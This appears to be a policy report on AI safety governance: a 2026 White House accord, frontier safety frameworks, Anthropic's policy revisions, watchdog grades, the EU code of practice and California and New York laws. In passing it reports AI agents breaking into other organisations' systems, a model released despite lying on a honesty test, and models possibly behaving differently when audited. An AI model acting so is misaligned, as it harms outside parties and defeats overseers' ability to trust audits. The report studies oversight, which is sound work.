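> Every six months, each company that lets AI agents use software tools shall have an independent auditor run its most capable model in the company's test environments. The auditor shall record each connection to an outside system that the company had not approved in advance. The company shall publish the auditor's name, the number of tests, the number of such connections and what it did about each one. It may withhold details that would help an attacker.

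This covers only one danger. A model might also behave differently in an audit than in ordinary use, and a company could approve so many connections in advance that few would count as violations. Still, readers could compare companies and see whether the number of violations fell.

### Supporters and critics

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also preferred working with the companies to regulating them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He thought the audits and reviews should give people more confidence in the technology.

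The National Law Review makes a better argument for the accord's flexibility. Developers know things about their systems that regulators don't, and rules that prescribe every safeguard could soon become obsolete. Banking and other industries also use independent testing, so managers there aren't the only people who decide whether their own controls work. This is a good reason to let auditors update their methods, but not to let companies keep the results private, since a company can publish an audit's findings however often the methods change.

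Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which may close some of these gaps. But they have a conflict of interest, because they would have to pay to meet any strict standards they write. The IETF has the same conflict, though it at least publishes its drafts and lets anyone comment.

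Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, raised a different concern about the audits. In an opinion article in *Schellman CEO* with a headline about a "giant loophole", Desai (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is still fair because an independent auditor is not necessarily competent.

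The accord creates no penalties and gives no agency the job of supervising compliance, so a company cannot be fined for skipping an audit as it could be if a statute required one. Companies have their own reasons to control their agents, since a break-in can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. But those reasons existed before the accord, and Anthropic and OpenAI were already listening to outside reviewers such as METR. If these two companies report a working system of controls next year, much of it might have existed without the accord. The accord could change more at companies with less experience of outside review.

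### The deadlines set in December

The accord originally had no dates. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026 to set some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which quotes a White House statement. The statement listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where the accord had listed xAI.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
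|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Dates make the accord more precise, since each company either will or won't have hired an auditor by New Year's Day. The other December milestone is less demanding than it may seem, because a company only has to announce a process and can put the controls in place later. The board meeting commitment is weaker still, because a company that aims to hold one in January and holds it in June has arguably kept its word.

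The deadlines also come in an awkward order, because companies have to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. An auditor hired early could help a company write better standards, but would later be judging its own work. The statement, as CNA reports it, does not specify whether all six companies will share the same minimum standards.

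The accord requires an announcement only of the process for internal controls. An outsider can check the other milestones only if the companies or the White House publish the auditors' names, the standards and the dates of the board meetings. The government will have an early opportunity to publish these details when it reports on AI. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate AI policy, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Counting from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the companies' deadlines.

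## Frontier safety frameworks since the Seoul summit

Under the 2026 accord, each company decides which test results would stop a release. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 16 AI developers promised to publish such decisions in advance. Each would write a policy, called a frontier safety framework, explaining how it would look for severe risks in its most capable models and what it would do if it found them. Most of the signatories published one, but several of the largest developers later loosened their provisions on pausing.

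### What the signatories promised

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) appeared on 21 May 2024. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it chose them;
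- describe the mitigations that would keep risks below those thresholds;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if no mitigation could do so;
- tell the public how it was carrying out these promises, and what part outsiders played in checking them.

The promise not to deploy is strict for a voluntary document, but it depends on thresholds that each company sets. A company that sets a high threshold, or never concludes that a model has crossed it, may never have to hold one back. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but did not specify who would assess this. Each company could also withhold sensitive commercial information if it judged that publishing it would do disproportionate harm.

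The companies' thresholds for biological weapons show how much this freedom matters. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival had already released a model that helps novices build a known weapon, an equally helpful model from OpenAI or Google DeepMind would still count as dangerous, because neither company's baseline includes the rival's model. Meta could argue that its own model was no longer unique. None of the three definitions sets a numerical cutoff for test scores.

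### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments. Four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories by February 2025. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR had compared three frameworks in August 2024, and its list of 12 companies was unchanged in December 2025.

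Of the remaining eight signatories (out of 20), IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing that METR counted. Ten of the original 16 signatories had a framework.

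Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no frontier safety framework in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute also found no framework at two other leading Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, neither of which had signed at Seoul.

Counting frameworks makes the signatories look more compliant than they were. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic, though these grades are one group's judgement. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although METR counted both as having frameworks a few weeks later. The two counts are compatible because METR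 checked whether a framework existed, while The Midas Project checked whether it was complete.

The deadline appears to have prompted some companies to publish, since the number of frameworks rose quickly as it approached and then stayed the same for the rest of 2025, when latecomers faced no penalty. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the promise was made, and some of the other companies might have copied them even without a summit. Laws in the EU and some US states have since begun to require frameworks from large developers, so any published in 2026 are weaker evidence about the effect of voluntary promises.

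### Common and rare elements

METR also recorded which elements each framework contained in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the deployed model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
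| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Two of the three universal elements, plans to update the framework and oversight, require little of a company. Planning to update the framework takes almost no effort, and the company can still weaken it later. METR counted intentions to set up oversight, so a company could qualify without giving anyone the power to overrule its managers.

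Cost alone doesn't explain the table. Protecting model weights against skilled thieves is expensive, yet 11 frameworks cover it, and much of the benefit goes to the company. Safeguards on deployed models also protect the developer from scandals and lawsuits. Thorough testing works against the company's interests, because a developer that draws out more of a model's abilities is more likely to find that the model has crossed a threshold. Testing also takes skilled staff, which may be why smaller developers leave it out.

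The Seoul promise covered both development and deployment. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI set conditions for halting both. These six are also the only ones with all nine elements. Cohere's framework sets no conditions for halting either, and it focuses more on harms such as malware and discrimination than on catastrophes.

Still, nine of the 12 companies said when they would halt a deployment, even though halting one could cost them far more than anything else in the table. One explanation is that such a promise costs nothing until a model comes close to a threshold. Keeping it becomes more expensive as models become more capable.

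METR's table also can't show how firm each promise is. It counts both Meta and xAI as having thresholds, but Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't mitigate the risk, while xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Internet standards use MUST for the first kind of commitment and MAY for the second.

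### Anthropic gives up the unconditional pause

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised in this first version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

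Early revisions to Anthropic's framework relaxed some of the details. In October 2024 the company doubled the permitted interval between full assessments for improvements made after a model's main training, from three months to six, saying that frequent testing had left too little time for better testing. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 security standard for more dangerous models, it decided that the standard need not stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model, and that the greater danger was many users finding a way around the safeguards.

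Anthropic's rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. It separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promised to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Its own commitments fall furthest short of that standard for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of these models restrict what their own staff can do, including the chief executive, and make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Its own plan contains security research projects, central records of AI development for automated systems to search, and tests of its models' behaviour. These measures may reduce the risk, but Anthropic does not guarantee that they will reduce it enough.

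Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a separate announcement. It had expected its thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more capable models came out before such studies finished.

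Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as models approached the thresholds, but they had done little. Finally, it doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called its own highest security level "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined its future requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

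The RAND finding is good evidence that some of the old requirements might have been infeasible. It is weaker support for giving up the pause, because a company that can't protect a model can still decline to build it. Anthropic's case for giving up the pause therefore rests mainly on competition. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

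Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments could be relied on, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), answered that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

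Karnofsky is right about the policy's text, so it is hard to say that Anthropic broke its own rules. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw before it becomes hard to keep. The Seoul text has a similar weakness. It lets signatories change their approaches, including the promise not to deploy, as the science evolves, provided they publish their reasons. Anthropic published its reasons, though the main one was competition rather than science.

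Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to build classifiers, programs that block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic would have built them anyway.

The rewrite also made some of Anthropic's conduct easier to check. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, grade itself publicly against a list of safety goals, and hire an outsider about once a year to review whether it followed its main procedures. Readers can see whether a report is late, whereas the old promise depended on a threshold that even Anthropic found hard to recognise. But a company can publish every report on time and still release a model whose risks it considers too high for the industry.

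Anthropic has kept revising the policy. According to the company, version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. Version 3.4 repeats the argument about competition, and METR's *Published company policies* lists no later version.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise with separate promises for three situations:

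| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
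| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the table, Anthropic's promise to delay does not cover cases where competitors are close behind and at least one of them has weak safeguards, even if the others are careful. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and it warns that it will often have too little information to know which situation applies.

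Here the cost of a safety measure depends on what rivals do, whereas the adoption rule at the start of this report treats it as fixed. In a hypothetical example, a developer can delay a model for three months to finish a safeguard that would save it $40 million in accidents and lawsuits.

| In millions of dollars (invented) | Rival also delays | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the safeguard to the developer | 40 | 40 |
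| Cost of the delay | 30 | 80 |
| Developer's choice | delays | goes ahead |

The delay costs more when the rival goes ahead, because customers who switch may never return. If q is the chance that the rival also delays, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 30q + 80(1 − q), or 80 − 50q. This is less than $40 million only when q is above 0.8. Two developers with these costs would each prefer that both delay, but each would go ahead unless it was more than 80% sure that the other would delay. A conditional promise can help them if each can check what the other is doing.

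A reliable way of checking whether developers had kept a promise to delay would not be enough if a developer could win its rival's customers by breaking it. Suppose that going ahead alone would bring in an extra $20 million. Delaying would then cost a developer $50 million even if its rival also delayed, so both would go ahead, and checking would only confirm that they had. They would delay only if the expected penalty for breaking the promise were more than $10 million. A law or a binding contract could impose such a penalty.

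How much a company's safeguards benefit everyone else can also depend on what its competitors do. If one company blocks questions about biological weapons and another answers them, an attacker can use the second company's model. This argument is much less convincing for dangers that come from a company's own systems. Better controls at Anthropic could have prevented its models' break-ins at other organisations, whatever OpenAI was doing. Competition can explain why a company is reluctant to pay for such controls, but it doesn't make them less useful.

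By July 2026, public calls for restraint came with similar conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. None of the companies offered to stop first. According to the Future of Life Institute, each proposal depended on several well-funded companies in several countries stopping together under terms they could verify.

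### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from their commitments. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews evidence on dangerous capabilities. The same reviewer said that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own framework.

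These are reviewers' judgements, and they don't fully agree with METR's table, which in December 2025 still listed conditions for halting both development and deployment at all three companies. Some of the wording may have changed after that. A framework can also keep a clause about halting while another clause lets the company override it, in which case METR would still count it. The institute's findings on frameworks summarise the changes without directly comparing the old and new clauses, so they are better evidence of the general direction of change than of how much each company changed.

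The same companies strengthened other parts of their frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and models used inside the company. Meta explained in more detail how it identifies risks and which attacks it considers. These additions require more analysis and testing, whereas a pause would delay a product.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

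The July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. They used absolute standards, so every company could have received an A. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

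| Company | Overall score, out of 4.3 | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

xAI has published a framework but scored only slightly better on frameworks than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none but got some credit for their safety teams. The Seoul signatories had promised to assign roles and responsibilities for carrying out their frameworks, but reviewers found that xAI named nobody with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold. Among the leaders, they found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement, and they criticized Meta for giving its board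 no power over deployment decisions.

Few of the companies' thresholds were quantitative. The reviewers saw the weakening of pause commitments as an industry-wide problem, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If each company relaxes its rules because others might, safety standards fall toward those of the least careful developer.

The letter grades suggest more precision than the method allows. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute reports the grade as a C+ in one place and a C in another. A slightly different choice of reviewers could have changed the grade, and readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed because their individual grades are confidential.

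The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and often can't tell poor safety from poor disclosure. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they scored the White House commitments. The index also gives companies credit for some things that are not safety practices, such as answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that call for serious reasons and still test its models carefully.

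Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel more optimistic about AI might have given higher grades. But readers can check whether a company has published a framework, or whether that framework makes a pause depend on competitors, without sharing the institute's views.

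Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models. It argued that its customers can download its models and add whatever safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The point about scrutiny is reasonable, since researchers can study open weights without asking permission. But customers can also remove safeguards, and Mistral did not explain in its reply why it has not published the framework it promised in Seoul. The Seoul text makes no exception for open models, and OpenAI applied its own framework to gpt-oss, whose weights it released.

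The index may have some influence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that few had wanted to take part at first. Five of the nine companies answered this time: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The institute also recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind each restore a promise to pause, which is far harder than answering a survey.

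### The G7's questionnaire

The G7 group of wealthy democracies asks less of developers. Under the reporting framework of its Hiroshima AI Process, companies voluntarily answer questions about how they manage risk, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers. At least 20 developers have taken part. In September 2025, the OECD published a report on the answers, which the Future of Life Institute describes as one of the first comparisons of companies' practices based on such disclosures.

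Because the companies answer the same questions, their answers are easier to compare than frameworks that each define danger differently. But companies don't have to name a result that would make them stop. A company can take part without changing anything it does, so participation is weaker evidence of adoption than publishing a framework with thresholds. The answers are also self-reported, so a company could describe its testing in detail but omit the tests it skipped, and readers couldn't tell from the questionnaire.

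## The EU code of practice and US state laws

Since the Seoul summit, the European Union and several US states have written into law some of what developers promised there. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### A voluntary code and the duties beneath it

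The AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and agents. Each company must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk", must also test the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. These duties began on 2 August 2025.

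The Act leaves many details open. For example, it requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the EU published on 10 July 2025, supplies such details in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the few companies with models that pose systemic risk.

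Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but need to demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The code offers less protection than a harmonised European standard because following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

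### The dispute over outside testing

Companies, campaigners and researchers commented on three drafts of the code between November 2024 and March 2025. They disagreed most about whether to require outside assessment of a model before its release. A think tank called interface, which supported the requirement, described it as arguably the most contentious measure in the process.

Some respondents to the first draft wanted stricter rules on outside assessment, while others wanted it to be entirely voluntary. Developers said that the field was too young for a strict mandate, and feared that one would turn into a system of official approval before release. In response, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required a developer to use outside assessors for a particular risk if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market,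 or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself.

Industry kept pressing for outside assessment to be voluntary. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to encourage it, not require it. The paper argued that expert assessors were few, that there was no agreed way to judge whether their tests were valid, and that the Act lets developers choose internal or external testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, thought the third draft had "considerably diluted" the safeguards in the first, but welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

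The final text kept the requirement, despite what the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025), described as earlier discussions about removing it. Outside evaluators have to test the model unless one of two exceptions applies:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
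- The developer can't find a qualified evaluator, despite searching early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception will rarely apply to a company's new flagship model, which usually scores higher than the last one. It is more likely to apply to smaller or cheaper versions. However, a model released before the code can serve as the reference even if no outsider tested it, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

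The second exception states the second draft's "good faith effort" more exactly. Anyone can check whether a company published a call for evaluators and how long it stayed open, but it is harder to check whether the company turned down a qualified one.

The evaluators have to conduct tests themselves, so a methodology review like METR's for the gpt-oss tests would not meet the requirement. They also have to be financially independent of the developer, and the developer must give them adequate access, computing power and time. Samwald and colleagues say 20 business days is enough for most tests.

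An expert survey is relevant to industry's claim that the measure was premature. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 possible measures. The experts considered many of them effective and technically feasible. Three measures had more than 60% agreement in all four risk areas the survey covered: incident reporting and the sharing of security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release.

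All three have counterparts in the final code, though this can't be attributed to the survey because the first draft already covered outside assessment and incident reporting. The experts also rated technical feasibility, whereas industry complained partly about a shortage of assessors. These views are compatible, since a test may be possible even though too few people know how to run it. The exception for a failed search for assessors covers that situation.

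### From "undue delay" to a number of days

The second draft repeated the Act's phrase "undue delay" and said that signatories understood what it meant for incidents of differing seriousness. Respondents liked the commitment but asked the drafters to clarify which incidents counted and how to report them. The final text sets deadlines that run from the day the developer learns its model was involved.

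| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its records for five years, up from one year in the second draft. The deadlines don't apply in "exceptional circumstances", which the code does not define.

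OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out that month's break-in at Hugging Face, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the code covered the incident, OpenAI's first report was due within five days, by 25 July. Companies send these reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, so the public can't tell from the code alone whether a company met its deadline.

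Industry also wanted to remove reports of near misses, situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. The second draft only encouraged these reports, but according to the industry paper, the third required them. The final text doesn't require a separate report for a near miss. Developers have to mention near misses only when they are part of a pattern connected to a serious incident, though a near miss can also require a developer to reassess its framework or update its report on a model.

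### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

The second draft included possible performance indicators. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. Another was whether outside assessors got access to a released model within 30 days of asking.

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another unsigned paper in the German register, said many of the measures were too prescriptive and should focus on outcomes. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators and sharpened the reporting duties instead.

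This removed some numbers that an inspector could have checked. But a score of 100% would have meant little, because a company could have defined an unacceptable level for every risk and set every level far too high. Losing the indicator on access within 30 days matters more, because an evaluator would have known whether the company met it.

The final text relies more on general terms, which its glossary defines. A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as best, so these companies help set the standard. "State of the art" means the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. According to a recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

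This wording requires a developer to use state-of-the-art methods when it tests what its model can do, so it can't defend weak tests by pointing out that its rivals' tests are just as weak. The standard also rises as research improves, without anyone rewriting the code. But a developer can't look up what the state of the art requires at a given time, and a regulator needs experts to dispute the developer's answer. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, welcomed the simpler final text but complained that the testing duties were broad and vaguely worded. The wording became vaguer partly because industry had asked for less prescriptive rules.

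The industry paper on the third draft asked for harmful manipulation to come off the main list of risks, which every signatory has to assess, but the drafters kept it. The list no longer includes large-scale illegal discrimination, which was on it in the second draft. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe reported in *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

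### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller European firms for which the safety chapter has little relevance.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), and has to show by other means that it meets those duties. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either by January 2026, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which gives no reasons for them.

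Companies can sign the code without publishing a safety framework, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to what the public can read. Mistral signed, but still had no published framework in June 2026. The code commits developers of systemic-risk models to having a framework, but they give the full document to the AI Office and publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral may have sent the office an unpublished framework, or may not have a model that requires one.

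### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models for ignoring their duties. Since 2 August 2026, it can request documents, test models itself, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

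The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the regulator, described the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

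Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

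The second set is some of the best evidence of how companies respond to the Act, because publishing a summary is feasible and anyone can look for one. A year after the duty began, more than 30 companies had still not published one. This suggests that many companies did little while the Commission had no power to fine them. Not all of them necessarily broke the law, since the Act gives developers extra time for models already on the market in August 2025.

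Responding to incidents in which AI agents had entered other organisations' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is also building secure environments for testing advanced models itself.

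In October, the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab48 says the replies concern safety and security, but Mondaq links the figure of 30 to training data and copyright, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Arab48 also stresses that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

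Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could matter as much as the fines, because a company's safety staff can see whether it skipped a test, which outsiders can't tell from its published summary.

### Frameworks with legal force in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and if they make a material change to it, they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it.

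These laws are more like the rule against false advertising than a building code. The state mostly leaves companies to decide which results would stop a release, then penalises them if they don't do what they wrote. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for The Midas Project, the watchdog group that graded the Seoul promises.

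The maximum fine for a large developer is far higher in the EU than in California. A hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual turnover might save $30 million by skipping a test it had promised to run. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not deter it, even if the state were certain to find out. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, so a company that cared only about money would run the test if it saw more than a 5% chance of paying that much. A regulator might impose far less than the maximum, and bad publicity would also discourage skipping the test in both places.

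### Alleged breaches

Gallagher describes three cases in which a developer appeared to depart from its own framework:

| Developer and model | What the framework required | What the developer did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | No release if the model lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | Released it with a score of 71.9% | The limit didn't apply to a model for coding |
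| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model rated High in cybersecurity | Acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous and applied only to models that can also act alone for long periods |
| Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think update (February 2026) | New evaluations after a "material increase in performance" | Cited evaluations of an earlier model, though the update's score on a reasoning test had risen from 31.1% to 84.6% | The earlier evaluations applied, and further checks had found the model safe |

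xAI released its model before SB 53 took effect, so only the OpenAI and Google cases could fall under that law. Gallagher reports no ruling on either of them. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that OpenAI's wording was not ambiguous, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

Outsiders can more easily tell that a company has broken a promise when its framework is worded precisely. The xAI case is the easiest to judge because the company had published a number. Whether Google's update was "material" depends on interpretation, although the company's position is hard to defend given that a score more than doubled.

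There is little evidence so far that the state laws have changed how many frameworks exist. METR's count was still 12 in December 2025, just before the California law took effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited by Gallagher, also counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and it found the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain.

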